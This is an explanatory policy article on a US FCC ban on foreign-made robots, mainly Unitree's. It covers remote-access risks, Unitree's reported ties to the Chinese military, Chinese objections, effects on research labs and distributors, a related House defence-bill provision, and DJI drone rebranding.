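In these scenarios the robot is in an American home, factory or prison, and a foreign state reaches it remotely through the maker's servers, a software update or a flaw in the connection. China could study Unitree's robots in Hangzhou, where the company is based, so it wouldn't need the ones in America to learn how they work. By contrast, a state that buys another country's robot to study has the machine but doesn't control the maker or its servers.

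The ban only loosely matches the concern about remote access. An American-made robot dog with Chinese software is exempt, even though an intruder would use the software to gain access. The Department of War asks about the origin of a robot's software only when someone applies for approval. A Swiss robot needs that approval even if its maker has an excellent security record. The concern about supplies explains the ban's emphasis on American parts much better.

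### Unitree's links to the Chinese military

American politicians often justify restrictions by pointing to Unitree's ties with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The most detailed public account of these ties comes from Kharon, the research company that also examined Unitree's suppliers.

Kharon reports that Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robot dogs in a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and that the Chinese military released a film in April 2025, "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with the Go2's logo fires an automatic rifle. Kharon could not establish how the military got the robots.

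Procurement records list universities that bought Unitree products between 2018 and May 2025. At least eight of them held licences for classified defence work, and at least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. The listed universities include Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States added in 2020 over missile programmes. North University of China does weapons research for the PLA. In December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the pledge against arming robots, the university stated in documents that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

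Kharon also found that Unitree developed an inspection robot with Huawei in 2023 and that, according to a government document, emergency state funding saved Unitree from possible collapse in 2017.

Unitree has said it does not sell to China's military. It did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises, its university customers or any agreements with the PLA. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, noted that Chinese rules from March 2025 would make it illegal for the company to disclose what it knew about the PLA's use of its robots.

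The videos prove little about Unitree's conduct, since an army can buy a Go2 from a shop, and US Marines have also put a rocket launcher on a Go1. The purchase by weapons researchers at North University of China is stronger evidence. If Unitree reviewed that customer's intended use, as the pledge required "when possible", it either missed a stated military purpose or accepted it. Kharon's findings give Americans a reason to distrust the company, but they don't show that it has misused its access to their robots, for example to spy on the owners.

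These ties also do not affect whether Unitree's robots are on the Covered List, so the ban would apply even if the company had never sold a robot to a university.

### Beijing's objection

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing national security claims to suppress Chinese companies, according to Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*. She said protectionism would hurt American businesses and consumers, and that China would "take necessary measures".

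A good deal of evidence supports the charge of protectionism. American robot makers had lobbied for months for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. The ban also applies to allied countries, and applicants for approval must promise American jobs and factory space, which don't make robots more secure against hacking. Peter Cowhey, a trade specialist and former FCC official, called the ban "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution" because it includes no mechanism for replacing the Chinese products with American ones.

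But a policy can both protect an industry and address a real danger. The Unitree flaws existed regardless of US officials' motives, and Chinese officials have also restricted foreign technology on security grounds.

### Laboratories and start-ups that used Unitree robots

American researchers bear part of the ban's burden. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, reviewed 31 papers on research led by American universities with humanoids or robot dogs. The researchers used Unitree robots in 28 of them. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising given how expensive the alternatives are.

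These laboratories can keep their robots and buy more of the same models, but they will not be able to buy the next generation, which competitors in Europe and Asia can buy. Jeff Burnstein, the association's president, expects start-ups that build on cheap imported robots to face higher costs and fewer choices.

The FCC's rules let companies import up to 4,000 units of an unauthorised device for research and development. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40 for foreign robots. That would be more than enough for a laboratory to take one apart, but too few for a company to test a fleet in several warehouses.

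The lower limit would therefore still allow independent security research. But if new Chinese models become rare in the United States, fewer American researchers will examine them, and the remaining owners may hear about flaws later.

### RoboStore's move to American production

RoboStore, on Long Island, New York, was Unitree's main American distributor. Its founder, Teddy Haggerty, said in Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) that it has sold more than 1,500 robots and worked with over 150 universities. Its customers include Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI.

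The company now plans to build its own robots through a new business, Robo Inc. According to Humanoid Guide's *RoboStore plans US humanoid robot production for 2027*, Robo Inc. expects a plant of 66,000 square feet (about 6,100 square metres) to be fully open by the first fiscal quarter of 2027. Its first humanoid projects are a wheeled machine for healthcare and a robot for universities.

This looks like the result the American government wanted, but the ban can't be the only cause. The Robot Report reports that Robo Inc. emerged after a year of working in secret, so the planning began well before July 2026. The company also intends to use global supply chains. If it buys its actuators abroad, a robot it assembles on Long Island could still count as foreign under the 65% test.

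RoboStore has promised to keep supplying parts, repairs and upgrades for the robots it has sold. Its customers will need that support because they can't simply replace an old Unitree model with a new one.

### The House ban on Pentagon purchases

The FCC's action does not affect what the federal government buys. Six days earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a separate measure on that, section 163 of its annual defence bill. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's blog, the section would forbid the Department of Defense to buy humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. It would exempt permanently installed industrial robots and regulated medical aids.

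The measure had not become law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed the defence bill, but that in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved a version. The ban will take effect only if both chambers agree to keep it in the final bill and the president signs it.

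Cleary's lawyers expect it to have little practical effect because the Pentagon already restricts such purchases. It also covers only humanoids, so it would not have stopped the Army from buying the two Go2 robot dogs it got a waiver for in 2023.

The measure shares its short name, the GUARD Act, with a bill that Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) reports that the June bill concerned the Covered List and would have had security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries. The FCC's listing of all foreign models has made much of that bill unnecessary.

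### DJI drones under other names

Import bans can fail if a company sells the same product under another name. Drones offer the best-known recent allegations.

In July 2025, The Verge reported on the SkyRover X1, a drone sold on Amazon that closely resembled DJI's Mini 4 Pro. Security researchers had found that its app relied on DJI's online services. DJI could neither confirm nor deny to The Verge that it was behind the drone.

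In February 2026 the Texas attorney general sued another seller, Anzu Robotics, alleging that it had misled buyers about its connection to DJI. Anzu had said publicly in 2024 that it used technology licensed from DJI. Licensing is lawful, so the dispute is largely about whether Anzu told customers enough.

No US regulator appears to have established that DJI owned or controlled either seller. There is good evidence that both sellers' drones share technology with DJI's, but it could come from a licence, a supply contract or common ownership, and outsiders can't tell which by examining a drone. The SkyRover also went on sale before DJI joined the Covered List in December 2025, so there was no FCC ban to evade at the time. DJI did have another reason to want a different brand, because American customs officers had been holding some of its shipments over suspected forced labour, an accusation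 DJI denies.

The FCC has since made rebranding less useful. Its restrictions on listed companies extend to their subsidiaries and affiliates, including those it has not yet identified. Since 13 October 2026 it has also refused to authorise certain products that contain processors or similar "logic-bearing" components from listed companies. According to Wiley, it soon barred two products because of parts from a Huawei subsidiary. The list covers DJI by referring to a law that names the company, so a new brand that uses DJI electronics would probably be refused authorisation too.

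A new name would not get a robot around the ban, which depends on where the robot is made. A dishonest company would have to lie about its factory or the cost of its parts. Applicants make the first assessment themselves by certifying that their product is not on the list, and an inspector can't tell what an actuator cost by opening the robot. The FCC has proposed requiring lists of hardware and software components, which would at least give investigators something to check. Companies that sell banned robots risk fines, seizure of the goods and, if they do it knowingly, prosecution.

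### What the ban does for physical access

The ban will probably reduce Americans' exposure to foreign robots, but slowly, because the robots already in the country stay connected and shops can still sell older models. Manufacturers can keep sending updates, which fix flaws but could also introduce new ones. If the FCC lets its permission for updates lapse in 2029, no one will be allowed to fix known flaws in these ageing robots, and the ban will have made them less safe.

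The ban does not protect American robots sold abroad. A foreign laboratory can still buy Boston Dynamics' Spot or a similar machine through a distributor and take it apart, subject only to American export rules, which have no entry for ordinary robot dogs. The Covered List also does not stop a foreign state's intermediary from buying an American robot inside the United States.

If the ban works as intended, American homes and warehouses will gradually fill with American robots. A foreign intelligence service that now learns about those places through Chinese models may then have more reason to buy an American robot and look for a flaw that all the others share.
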